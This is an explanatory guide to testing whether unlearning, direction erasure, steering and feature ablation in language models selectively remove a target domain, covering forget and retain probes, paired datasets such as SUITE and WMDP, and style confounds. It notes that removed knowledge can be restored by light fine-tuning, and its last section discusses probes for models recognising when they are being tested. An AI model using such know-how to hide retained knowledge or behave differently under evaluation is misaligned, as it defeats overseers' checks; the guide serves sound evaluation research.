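# Using Forget and Retain Probes to Test Whether a Model Intervention Is Selective

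## What forget and retain probes measure

A language model stores information about every subject in one shared set of weights. Developers sometimes want to change only part of that information, such as hazardous biology or facts about a private person who has asked for deletion. Researchers call an intervention selective when it changes the model's information about one domain and leaves the rest unchanged.

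Forget and retain probes test whether an intervention is selective by examining the model's internal states as well as its answers. The tester assembles two sets of text or questions. The forget set covers the domain the intervention should change, and the retain set covers what it should preserve. The tester runs both sets through the model before and after the intervention, and uses small classifiers, called probes, to measure what information the internal states carry each time.

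### Layers, activations and linear probes

A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer ℓ as a sum:

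h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention module has added its part. Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the model carries a running sum from bottom to top, which researchers call the residual stream. From here on, an activation is the value of that sum at one token after one layer. The model converts the last activation into a probability for every possible next token. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a fact can be present halfway up the model and never reach the output.

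A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and outputs a label. The tester collects activations whose labels are known, fits the weights on some of them and measures accuracy on the others, without changing the model. High accuracy means that a weighted sum can extract the label from the activation. However, as Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may never use the information a probe finds. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent, or that it is present in a form a linear classifier can't extract.

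### The main kinds of intervention

Unlearning by fine-tuning trains the model further with an objective meant to remove what it learned from the forget set. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes the common variants. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss (its prediction error) on forget text and, without a constraint, ruins the whole model. Gradient difference raises the loss on forget text while lowering it on retain text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget answers as the dispreferred responses in a preference comparison. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations on forget text towards a random target.

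Erasing a direction works on activations. If w is the direction a linear probe uses to detect some property, the edit subtracts the part of each activation h that lies along it:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the first coordinate becomes zero and the second is unchanged. Removing one direction is often not enough, because other directions may carry the same information. LEACE, a more thorough edit, removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the chosen label.

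Steering adds a vector v to the activation h, giving h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Often v is the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting groups of prompts, such as those it refuses and those it answers.

Switching off learned features requires a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these autoencoders, describes how to do this for biology. The tester looks for features that fire on biology text but seldom on general Wikipedia text, then sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The tester measures the loss of biology knowledge with hazardous-biology questions and the damage to other knowledge with exam questions from other subjects.

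Fine-tuning permanently changes the weights. The other three edits, when they run during inference, leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit. A claim that such an edit "removed" knowledge can therefore apply only to the model while the edit is running.

### Three claims in one

The claim that an intervention selectively removed biology from a model has three parts: how well the model handles biology changed, how well it handles other subjects did not, and the change affected knowledge of biology rather than the surface features of biology text. Each part needs its own evidence because any one can be false while the other two are true.

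In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia with a method that confines biology knowledge to certain weights and then deletes those weights. They noted that a higher loss on forget text could just mean a worse model, so they plotted the biology loss against the loss on general knowledge and, separately, against the loss on subjects adjacent to biology. The adjacent subjects are a near retain set, one that closely resembles the forget set, and general knowledge is a far one. Damage tends to spread to the near set first, so a far set alone can miss it.

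Preservation alone is easy to achieve, because an intervention that does nothing preserves everything. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and therefore scores preservation together with completeness, which is how thoroughly the target changed. Every method it tested on BERT, a 2018 language model, showed a tradeoff between the two.

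The claim about knowledge is the easiest to overlook. Forget and retain texts usually come from different places and differ in vocabulary, length and layout, and a probe will use any difference that helps separate them. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning problems apart with 100% balanced accuracy at layer 32, about four fifths of the way up the model. A permutation test, which refits the probe on shuffled labels, put the probability of getting such a result by chance below 0.0002. Yet differences in the format of the problems explained all of the separation, and the model's reasoning did not vary with the type of problem. The permutation test was still correct, because it tests only whether labels and activations are related, not why they are.

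### Domain probes and answer probes

A domain probe predicts whether a text belongs to the forget or the retain domain. An answer probe predicts the correct answer to a question. Both can be linear classifiers on the same activations, and papers call both evidence about what a model "still encodes". Many errors in testing selectivity come from reporting a domain probe's result as if it were an answer probe's. This is tempting because a domain probe needs only text from each domain, while an answer probe needs questions with known answers.

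In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) made up 156 names and gave each person a birth city from a list of 12. Kaleem fine-tuned small language models on the cities of 48 forget people and 60 retain people. The other 48 people formed a never-taught control set, whose cities no model in the test had learned. The answer probe takes the activation at the end of a prompt such as "[name] was born in the city of" and predicts the city. It never trains on prompts about the person it scores. Because the cities are arbitrary, the name gives no clue to the city, so the probe can consistently beat the chance rate of 1 in 12 only if the model has the fact.

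Now suppose a tester takes the birthplace prompts as the forget set and sentences about chemistry as the retain set, and fits a domain probe on a model that has never met any of these people. It should score close to 100%. Predicting the next word after "was born in the city of" requires a different internal state from predicting it after "the boiling point of water is", and any competent model will have formed that difference from ordinary text. The answer probe has nothing to find. In Kaleem's own never-taught version of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it was right 10% of the time, against a chance rate of 8.3%. The pattern to expect looks like this:

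| Model | Names the right city | Domain probe | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the cities | yes | near 100% | well above chance |
| Learned them, then stopped giving them | no | near 100% | well above chance |
| Never learned them | no | near 100% | about chance |

The domain probe's column has the same value in every row, and this would be true whether the unlearning method worked perfectly or not at all.

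In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 language models, from GPT-2 Small to a model with 24 billion parameters. In most of the 15 pairings of fields, a linear boundary separated the activations perfectly; the usual exception was computer science against electrical engineering. They then masked words, starting with the rarest. In the two larger models they tested this way, most pairs stayed highly separable until 50 to 60% of the keywords were masked. Removing the jargon from a forget set therefore will not turn a domain probe into a test of knowledge.

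The most direct evidence comes from image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) retrained networks from scratch with one category of picture left out. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the retrained network never predicted the missing category, so its accuracy there was 0%. But a linear probe on its internal features identified those pictures 77% of the time, compared with 94% for the network that had been trained on them. On CIFAR-100, with one of its hundred categories left out, the probe did better on the retrained network (85%) than on the original (75%). Features learned from some categories, such as cats and trucks, can also identify pictures from a category left out of training, such as dogs.

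That result changes how to interpret the scores of the unlearning methods in the same experiment. The CIFAR-10 probe still scored 92% after a method that assigns random labels to the forget pictures, and 67% after NegGrad+. Compared with the 77% for a network that never saw the category, only the random-label score is too high, though both would look like failures if the target were zero. These are vision models, but the topic of a text is as visible to a language model as the category of a picture is to them.

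Chance accuracy is therefore the wrong target for a domain probe. A model that could no longer tell biology from history would be more damaged than one that had never been trained on biology. Accuracy can even rise when an intervention works. For example, RMU displaces the activations on forget text, and the probe may easily detect that displacement. A domain probe can still show whether an intervention rearranged the activations on a topic, and at which layers. Measuring what the model knows about the topic requires an answer probe.

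*Cascade* (2026) evaluates its unlearning method for language models with a domain test on 400 forget and 400 retain samples, and separately with probes that try to recover the target content from internal states. Probes can also be trained to give answers longer than one word. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder at each layer of an unlearned model to write out answers to part of the forget set, then scores it on forget questions it has not seen.

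### Two meanings of "selectivity"

In the literature, "selectivity" can describe either a probe or an intervention. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels. In tests on ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorise almost any labelling, so its success is weaker evidence about the activations.

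Canby and colleagues use "selective" to describe the intervention, and a footnote distinguishes this sense from Hewitt and Liang's. Their test sentences have a subject and a second noun, as in "the boy with the keys". The intervention changes how the model encodes the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural). It is selective if separately trained probes show no change in the encoded number of the second noun.

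The names "probe selectivity" and "intervention selectivity" help avoid confusion between the two quantities. Neither can be calculated from the other. For example, a 26-point gap on a control task can't be used to determine whether an unlearning method spared chemistry. But probe selectivity matters when a tester uses probes to measure intervention selectivity, because the tester assumes that the probes' results reflect information in the activations rather than the probes' capacity to memorise.

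### Present, suppressed and removed knowledge

Knowledge is present when the model encodes and expresses it. It is suppressed when the model still encodes it but no longer expresses it. It counts as removed when, on the tester's tests, the model is indistinguishable from one that never learned the material.

A right answer shows that the model still has the knowledge, but a wrong answer or a refusal is equally consistent with suppression and removal, because an output test measures only the end result of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues state the general rule that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. The difference between suppression and removal also matters in practice because, as Lee and colleagues note, attackers can restore supposedly erased knowledge with light fine-tuning or by manipulating activations.

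Kaleem measured the blind spot with models whose state was known in advance. To make a suppressed model, Kaleem ran NPO on a model that had learned the birth cities but froze its lower layers, so the activations there stayed identical to the taught model's and must still have contained the facts. A second model was never trained on the forget people. Kaleem compared the two using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person scores higher under one model than under the other; 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the models. Tests on the models' answers, including answers to reworded questions, scored 0.51 to 0.58. Tests on the models' internals and on how quickly the models relearned the facts scored 0.65 to 1.00. The models were small and the facts were single words, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

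Output probabilities did distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught model. The suppressed models gave the correct city a far lower probability, as if they had learned to avoid it. Detecting this requires access to the model's probabilities and a never-taught model for comparison. The difference shows that the intervention suppressed the answer too strongly, but not whether the model still stores the fact.

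### The order of the work

A test of selectivity starts with the datasets, because no later step can repair a forget set that differs from its retain set in layout as well as subject. The tester then checks for confounds, most importantly by training a baseline classifier on the text alone, without activations, to measure how much the text reveals. Probes are worth training only after these checks, and they need control tasks to identify any that merely memorise. The tester compares layers to find where the target knowledge enters the residual stream and where the model uses it, since a probe at the wrong depth can miss an intervention altogether. Measurements on the forget set test whether the knowledge is removed or only suppressed, and the tester repeats them on retain material both near to and far from the target subject. The final judgement must use both sets of results, so that a model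 fails if the intervention has broken it or left it unchanged.

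## Building paired forget and retain datasets

A forget set and a retain set should differ in subject but otherwise be as similar as possible. If the forget items are also longer, more technical or harder than the retain items, an intervention may affect them differently for any of those reasons. Testers reduce this problem by building the two sets together and matching each forget item with a retain item.

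*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example in SUITE, a dataset covering four subjects that a developer might want a model to forget: the 1986 Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. SUITE tests a model's answers rather than its activations, but the same questions can serve as prompts for probes.

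### Defining the target as a list of facts

Defining the target as whatever a collection of documents contains can leave it poorly matched to the test questions. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark from 2024, includes multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity and text corpora for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) checks how well the questions and corpora match by searching the corpus for the longer words (seven letters or more) in each correct answer. At least one word appears for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches are coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything in the cybersecurity corpus and still answer many of the cybersecurity questions.

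The tester should start instead with a written list of facts or, for a skill, a list of tasks with checkable results. SUITE has 25 facts for each topic, and Peleg and colleagues' rules for writing them are useful well beyond their own dataset:

- Each fact contains one detail. "The O-ring in the right-hand booster failed" is two facts, because it names both a part and a booster.
- The answer is one to four words long, and if it is a quantity, the question gives the unit.
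- Nobody should be able to guess the answer from a short list of options such as left and right.
- A description that stands in for the topic must fit only that topic. "The shuttle that was lost with seven crew" fits both Challenger and Columbia.

*From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes forgetting a whole domain, such as Harry Potter, from forgetting one statement, such as a character's age. A tester can list every statement to be forgotten in the second case, but can only sample a domain. The sample should cover the domain evenly, and the tester should keep some of its facts out of the intervention's training data to see whether the forgetting spreads to them.

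It also helps to keep harmless material out of the forget items. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a new forget corpus made from 189 WMDP biology questions with short answers. The corpus has three sentences for each question, which paraphrase the hazardous fact and contain almost nothing else. Unlearning with this corpus did much less damage to the rest of the model, which makes sense because ordinary biology belongs in the retain set.

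### Writing several phrasings of each fact

A model that fails one question may answer another about the same fact, so SUITE has three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the detail and asks for the topic, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" An indirect question refers to the topic without naming it, for example as "the disaster of January 1986", so the model must first work out which event the question is about.

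Each question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Anthropic's Claude wrote the variants for training and Google's Gemini wrote those for evaluation, so that an unlearning method could not do well by adapting to one model's phrasing. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no variant gets the model to produce it.

### One pair in full

The next step is to pair each forget item with one from the near retain set. The illustrative pair below is based on SUITE's Challenger topic, and the scores in its last row are made up.

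| | Forget item | Near retain item |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Who commanded the Challenger on its final flight? | Who commanded the Columbia on its final flight? |
| Reverse question | Which shuttle did Francis Scobee command on its final flight? | Which shuttle did Rick Husband command on its final flight? |
| Indirect question | Who commanded the shuttle that broke apart in January 1986? | Who commanded the shuttle that broke apart in February 2003? |
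| Blank to fill | The commander of the Challenger's final flight was ____. | The commander of the Columbia's final flight was ____. |
| Answer type | A person's full name | A person's full name |
| Correct before the intervention | 9 of 10 phrasings | 8 of 10 phrasings |

The two columns use the same templates and have the same number of words in every row. Both direct questions end with the same words, so the tester can read the activation at the same token in each. The names may still split into different numbers of tokens, which the tester should check with the model's tokenizer. The last row gives the baseline accuracy, the share of phrasings that the unaltered model answers correctly. If the model answered only two in ten of the Husband phrasings correctly, the tester would look for another retain fact, because accuracy that starts so low can't fall far enough to reveal much damage.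 The tester should also drop any forget fact that the model never gets right, since there is nothing to remove.

Near items can resemble the target in topic or in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measures similarity in sentence structure on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The target questions ask for an author's full name. Name questions about other authors score 0.45 for similarity to the targets, while questions about other details of the target authors, such as birthplace or job, score 0.23. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) also treats neighbours that are similar in form as a separate type. For example, unlearning the birth date of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian, could affect the same question about Donald Trump. The Columbia question is near in both topic and form, which makes it a demanding test, but damage there could come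 from either kind of resemblance.

Far retain items help tell these apart. "Who captained the Titanic on its final voyage?" keeps the form and changes the topic. SUITE's question about the year Julius Caesar was assassinated changes both. The tester should also combine some forget and retain questions in one prompt, because *SEPS* (2025) found failures on mixed prompts that separate tests had missed.

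The last component is the never-taught control set. The tester could invent a shuttle called the Halcyon, give it a commander with an invented name, and ask the model the same questions about it. No model has learned this fact, so the model's answers are wrong before and after the intervention. But the tester can compare the probability it gives the invented name, and its activations on the prompt, at both times. A change in either can't be a loss of knowledge, and it shows how much the intervention disturbs any prompt of this form.

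### Splitting by fact or entity

Training a probe requires splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Suppose the tester puts eight of ten phrasings of the Scobee question in the training set and the other two in the test set. The probe can learn from the eight that prompts about Challenger's commander have the label "Scobee", and it will then label the other two correctly even if the model never learned who commanded the flight. The high score would show only that the probe can recognise the shuttle's name.

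Therefore all phrasings of a fact must go into the same part. Facts about one person should also stay together, since the probe may recognise them by the name alone. Each forget item should stay with its retain partner, or the two parts may lose the balance that the pairing created.

A probe that chooses among fixed labels can't output "Scobee" if that name never appears in its training split. The dataset therefore needs answers that many entities share, such as a city or a decade, so that the probe can learn each answer from some entities and detect it in others.

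The intervention's training data should also be kept separate from the test items, except when the target is a fixed list of facts. A method meant to remove 25 listed facts has to be trained on those facts, so the tester can hold back only some phrasings of them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, accept testing on the training items when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number, but keep separate test items for a broader concept. Retain facts used for testing should never appear in the training data, because the claim is that the intervention left everything else intact, including facts that its training never protected.

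### What SUITE found

SUITE sorts the retain questions for each topic into up to 16 tiers, from most to least closely related. For Challenger, tier 0 is the shuttle's history apart from the accident, tier 1 is the Columbia disaster, tier 4 is the Apollo 13 mission, tier 10 is the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and tier 15 is the International Space Station. Tiers 0 to 10 have 50 questions each, half for training and half for testing, and tiers 11 to 15 are for testing only. Gemini proposed the tiers and the researchers corrected them by hand, so the order is a matter of judgement. For example, the Chernobyl accident (tier 3) ranks closer to Challenger than the launch of the Hubble telescope (tier 12).

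Three more groups of retain questions vary the form and vocabulary:

- Syntactic questions copy the sentence pattern of a forget question, as in "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?"
- Lexical questions reuse a word from the topic in another sense, as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.
- General knowledge questions have no connection with the topic.

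Peleg and colleagues rewrote the retain questions in the training data to match the style of the forget questions. They made three syntactic questions from each direct forget question and paired each one with the exact phrasing it copied. They then converted each tier question to the format of its forget partner, so that a sentence with a blank is paired with another sentence with a blank. A method trained on these pairs can't distinguish forget from retain questions by format and has to use their content.

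To see how much this adds, they built a second dataset for the Challenger topic, modeled on LKF, an older benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. The second dataset had only direct forget questions and took its retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. Its evaluation used reworded versions of the retain questions from training. They unlearned the topic in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with this second dataset and then scored the results with both evaluations. JensUn++ in the table is their own method, which trains the model to refuse.

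| Percentage correct | Forget: direct questions (older evaluation) | Forget: any SUITE question | Retain: training questions, tiers 1–5 (older evaluation) | Retain: new questions, tiers 1–5 | Retain: new questions, tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 16 | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 |
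| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0 |

RMU passes the older evaluation, with 4% of the facts left and retain accuracy almost unchanged. But at least one SUITE question still elicits each of the 25 facts, and the model has completely lost the shuttle's ordinary history. NPO's retain scores show why it matters to score training questions separately from new ones. Its accuracy on the training questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5% because the model learned their answers during unlearning, while its accuracy on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. A tester who saw only the training-question scores would conclude that NPO had improved the model's knowledge of spaceflight.

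The lexical questions showed another shortcut, in which RMU's disruption depended on a specific string of characters. It appeared wherever the capitalised word "Challenger" did, even in a question about the word's letters, but not for lowercase "challenger".

Better data also improved the unlearning, though not for every method. When the same methods trained on SUITE's own pairs, the share of facts that NPO left recoverable fell from 96% to 12%, and gradient difference's average retain accuracy rose from 23.8% to 45.2% (the original model's was 51.1%). But RMU still left all the facts recoverable, and NPO's average retain accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.8%.

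These figures come from one topic and one small model, and the older evaluation is a reconstruction of LKF's design. SUITE is also not fully paired, because it scores forget facts by their worst case over many phrasings but retain questions by their average, and it doesn't rephrase the retain questions in the evaluation. The baseline accuracies differ too, since the original model gets 92% on direct forget questions and 36% on the new questions from tiers 1 to 5. To compare the drops in accuracy on the two sides, a tester should use the same number of phrasings and the same scoring rule for both, and choose pairs with similar baselines.

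### Crossing domain with style

Interventions on a whole domain often use passages of text rather than questions, and passages are harder to match one by one. Here the tester can cross domain with style in a 2 by 2 design. Suppose the target is virology and the retain domain is geology. The tester collects research abstracts and encyclopedia entries for both, and measures how much the model's loss rises on each group after the intervention. The numbers here are made up:

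| | Research abstracts | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|
| Virology (forget) | FA = 0.9 | FE = 0.7 |
| Geology (retain) | RA = 0.4 | RE = 0.1 |

The comparison that isolates the domain is the one between virology and geology within a single style. The difference is 0.5 for abstracts and 0.6 for encyclopedia entries. The average of the two is the domain effect D, and the average difference between styles within a domain is the style effect S:

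D = ½[(FA − RA) + (FE − RE)] = 0.55

S = ½[(FA − FE) + (RA − RE)] = 0.25

If the tester had collected only virology abstracts and geology entries, the difference would be FA − RE = 0.8. This equals D + S, because adding the formulas for D and S cancels the other two cells. The tester would report an effect 45% larger than the true domain effect and could not find the error, because separating D from S requires the two missing cells. With the opposite pairing, virology entries against geology abstracts, the difference would be D − S = 0.3, and the intervention would look weaker than it is.

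If the two within-style differences are far apart, the tester should report both, because their average would not show the gap. An intervention that raises the loss on virology abstracts but not on virology encyclopedia entries has probably changed how the model handles one kind of document. The same design works for a domain probe, which the tester can train on abstracts from both domains and test on encyclopedia entries from both.

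If natural sources do not fill every cell, a language model can rewrite existing texts in the missing style. It should then rewrite the texts in all four cells, because otherwise its own writing style becomes a new difference between them. Crossing one style variable does not control others, such as length and difficulty, so a classifier trained on the text alone is still a necessary check.

The early work on WMDP took its forget and retain data from opposite corners of this table. The forget corpus consisted of scientific passages from the web. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) points out that WMDP supplies a retain corpus for each domain, but that the original paper used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain data when training RMU. Because the retain text was general encyclopedia prose, a method could lower its training loss partly by reacting to any technical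 writing.

WMDP's questions have a similar problem. The forget questions are at expert level, while the retain questions usually come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, in subjects such as college biology and computer security. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a simple filter that used a model with no knowledge of the WMDP corpora, and the filter still detected the difference in level between the two sets. Such a filter removes nothing from the model, so if it does well on a benchmark, another method's good score there can't show that the method removed anything.

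*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that the original corpora and Wikitext were hard to use with methods other than RMU, especially in biology. It therefore used Google's Gemini Flash to write questions and answers from both the forget and retain corpora. The final retain set was half these question-answer pairs and half Wikitext, so the forget and retain data partly shared a format.

### Facts that belong to both sets

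Peleg and colleagues found a question in LKF's Challenger forget set about which NASA centre is responsible for the Space Shuttle programme. This is a general fact about NASA, so a method that erased it would get credit for damaging knowledge the model should retain. They built tier 0 to mark the boundary between what the model should forget and what it should retain, with questions such as the year of Challenger's first flight. The boundary is sharpest in the topics about people, where the model should forget Jobs's illness but retain his career, or forget Spears's conservatorship but retain her songs.

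The forget and retain sets often contain different facts about the same name. For example, William Rogers led the commission that investigated the Challenger accident and had earlier been US secretary of state. The tester can put the first fact in the forget set and the second in the retain set. SUITE is stricter in its syntactic questions, which exclude every mission, person and organisation known mainly through the forget topic.

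Other facts belong to both the forget and retain topics. After the accident, President Reagan postponed his State of the Union address, which is part of the Challenger story and of the history of his presidency. Matching can't settle where such a fact goes, so the developer has to decide what the intervention is for. The tester should record that decision before seeing any results, because moving items between sets afterwards would let the tester turn a failure into a success. If nobody can decide, the fact should go on a separate list of borderline items that count towards neither score.

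A model can also infer forgotten facts from retained ones. If it retains the names and ranks of the people who died aboard Challenger on 28 January 1986, it may be able to infer who commanded the flight. A correct answer to an indirect question may then come from inference rather than from incomplete forgetting. For each target, the tester should list the retain facts from which it could be deduced.

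### Choosing near retain items automatically

Handwritten pairs are slow to produce, and testers tend to choose neighbours by their own sense of what is close. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses Wikipedia to choose neighbours for each person a language model should forget. It selects ten people whose pages and the target's page link to each other, preferring the most visited pages. Page views are a rough guide to whether the model has learned anything about a neighbour.

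Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, let the model's own activations decide. They worked with an image classifier. For each forget picture x they took the vector φ(x) that the original network produced, and searched the retain pictures of the same class for the one with the highest cosine similarity:

sim(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(y)‖)

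A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Some forget pictures shared a nearest neighbour, so 5,000 forget pictures gave 4,575 different retain pictures. The vectors must come from the model before the intervention, because the intervention may move the forget items away from their true neighbours.

When applying this method to a language model, it is safer to first select candidates with the same template and answer type as the forget item, then rank them by similarity. Prompts with the same template may have similar activations whatever they are about, so an unrestricted search could return prompts that resemble the forget item only in form. Someone should also read the closest matches, because the nearest neighbour of a forget item may be the same fact in other words.

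The near items need a separate score. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into an adjacent and a remote part, because an average over both can hide damage to the adjacent part. One of its cases is CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories in twenty groups of five. If a model forgets one category, the other four in its group are adjacent and the remaining 95 are remote. If accuracy then fell by 40 points on the adjacent categories and not at all on the remote ones, the average over all 99 would fall by only 1.6 points.

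Near items also make better training data for the intervention, though the gain may be small. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced a neighbour set with general Wikipedia text in two unlearning methods, the average score on neighbouring facts fell from 0.584 to 0.564 in one and from 0.616 to 0.603 in the other.

### Invented facts and natural knowledge

All the procedures so far assume that the tester can find out what the model learned. This is difficult with natural knowledge, because few people can search a large model's training data and almost nobody can retrain such a model without the forget topic. The tester can instead train the model on invented facts and so decide what it learns.

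Kaleem's small dataset of forget, retain and never-taught people, each with an arbitrary birth city, is an example that others could copy. Each city, such as Paris, Cairo or Oslo, is a single token in both models Kaleem used, so a probe and a test of the model's answer can score the same thing, and no answer is partly correct. Each city belongs to 13 people, so favouring a common city can't improve a probe's score, and there are enough people per city to split the data by person. Six templates, such as "[name] grew up in", provide the training sentences for every taught person, and other templates are used only for testing.

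Because people are assigned to groups arbitrarily, the three sets differ only in the names and match in template, answer type and difficulty without a search for matching questions. In GPT-2 Small, however, RMU's push on the forget prompts worked against its protection of the retain prompts because the two kinds of prompt shared most of their words, and the model still answered 99% of the forget questions. Limiting the push to the last token of the prompt and the answer solved the problem in Qwen3-0.6B, but not in GPT-2. The design also has no tiers of distance from the forget set, so it can't show how far damage spreads through related knowledge.

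The tester has to fine-tune the model on invented facts, which can itself harm the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) measured how well models followed instructions before and after they learned the material of two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, and warns that this fine-tuning can reduce general ability. The baseline for retain items should therefore be the fine-tuned model before unlearning. Otherwise the tester would attribute damage from the fine-tuning to the unlearning.

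A more serious doubt is whether recently learned facts behave like older ones. Chew and colleagues compared the two in models that take images and text, using two pairs of datasets. One pair had real faces and invented identities, and the other had real and invented landmarks. The models knew the real ones from their original training and learned the invented ones by fine-tuning. They then ran NPO with identical settings on both kinds of knowledge. Accuracy on the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

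They also give a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Fine-tuned knowledge can in principle disappear at no cost, because restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning removes it and leaves everything else as it was. For pretrained knowledge no such earlier model exists. Let γ be the fall in the target score that counts as forgetting. Under the assumptions of their proof, the loss of other knowledge is at least

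μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants. The first term grows with the square of γ, so for large amounts of forgetting the minimum cost rises faster than the amount forgotten. The result depends on its assumptions, and the experiment used image questions, where the gap may be larger or smaller than in text. It also can't say whether the invented facts vanished quickly because they were recent or because they had few connections with anything else. Still, an unlearning method that succeeds on invented people may fail on real ones, and it may look more selective than it is.

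Natural facts are what developers actually want to remove, and they are connected to other knowledge in ways that make selective removal hard. But their boundaries are unclear, and there is no reference model that was never taught them. Shilov and colleagues took a middle way by training a model from scratch and controlling what it learned about real biology, but it was far smaller than the models in use.

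A careful tester will use both invented and natural facts. Invented facts can show whether a probe detects knowledge the model certainly has and finds nothing where it certainly has none. The test of the intervention itself should use paired natural facts from the domain that the claim is about. If a method can't preserve knowledge about the retain people in a dataset as clean as Kaleem's, there is little reason to expect it to preserve a model's ordinary knowledge of biology.

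## Checking whether style or difficulty explains the result

Matching forget and retain items makes a false finding of selectivity less likely, but the items may still differ in style (wording, layout, length or source) or difficulty. For example, if the forget questions are harder for the model, an intervention that damages everything equally can lower the forget score far more than the retain score and so look selective.

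### Training a classifier on the text alone

A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the same items, labels and train-test split as the probe, but takes features of the text as input instead of activations. The usual input is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Separate baselines that use only length, or only source markers such as dates and citation commands, help identify which feature predicts the label. The baseline should be the same kind of classifier as the probe, so that only the input differs.

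The standard for a good result depends on the probe. For an answer probe, the baseline should score near chance. It will for invented people with arbitrary birth cities, but it may not for real people, because a classifier given only the name "Giovanni Rossi" can guess an Italian city. For a domain probe, a bag of words will always separate virology from geology, since the subjects have different vocabularies. The tester therefore also needs a style-only baseline, which uses length, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "would". If that baseline separates the domains, the texts are not well matched in style.

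Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran this check on a dataset that several research groups use to study whether models recognise when they are being tested. Its 400 prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions in the "testing" class and real user requests in the "deployment" class. A bag-of-words classifier separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Length alone reached 0.595. The most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for testing and "write" and "message" for deployment, so the classifier had mostly learned to recognise multiple-choice questions, and a probe that scores well on this dataset may have done the same.

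A high baseline doesn't prove that a probe uses only the text. Noël's classifier was trained on the dataset's own labels and the probes were not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But when the words alone nearly determine the label, a high probe score is weak evidence that the probe detects anything else.

Comparing a probe with a random direction does not solve this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested probes on user conversations from one dataset and benchmark questions from another. The best layer in each of the six models scored above 0.7, and a random-probe control suggested that the separation was not a generic property of the activations. The control doesn't distinguish a direction for "this is a test" from a direction for "this came from a benchmark", because both would beat a random one.

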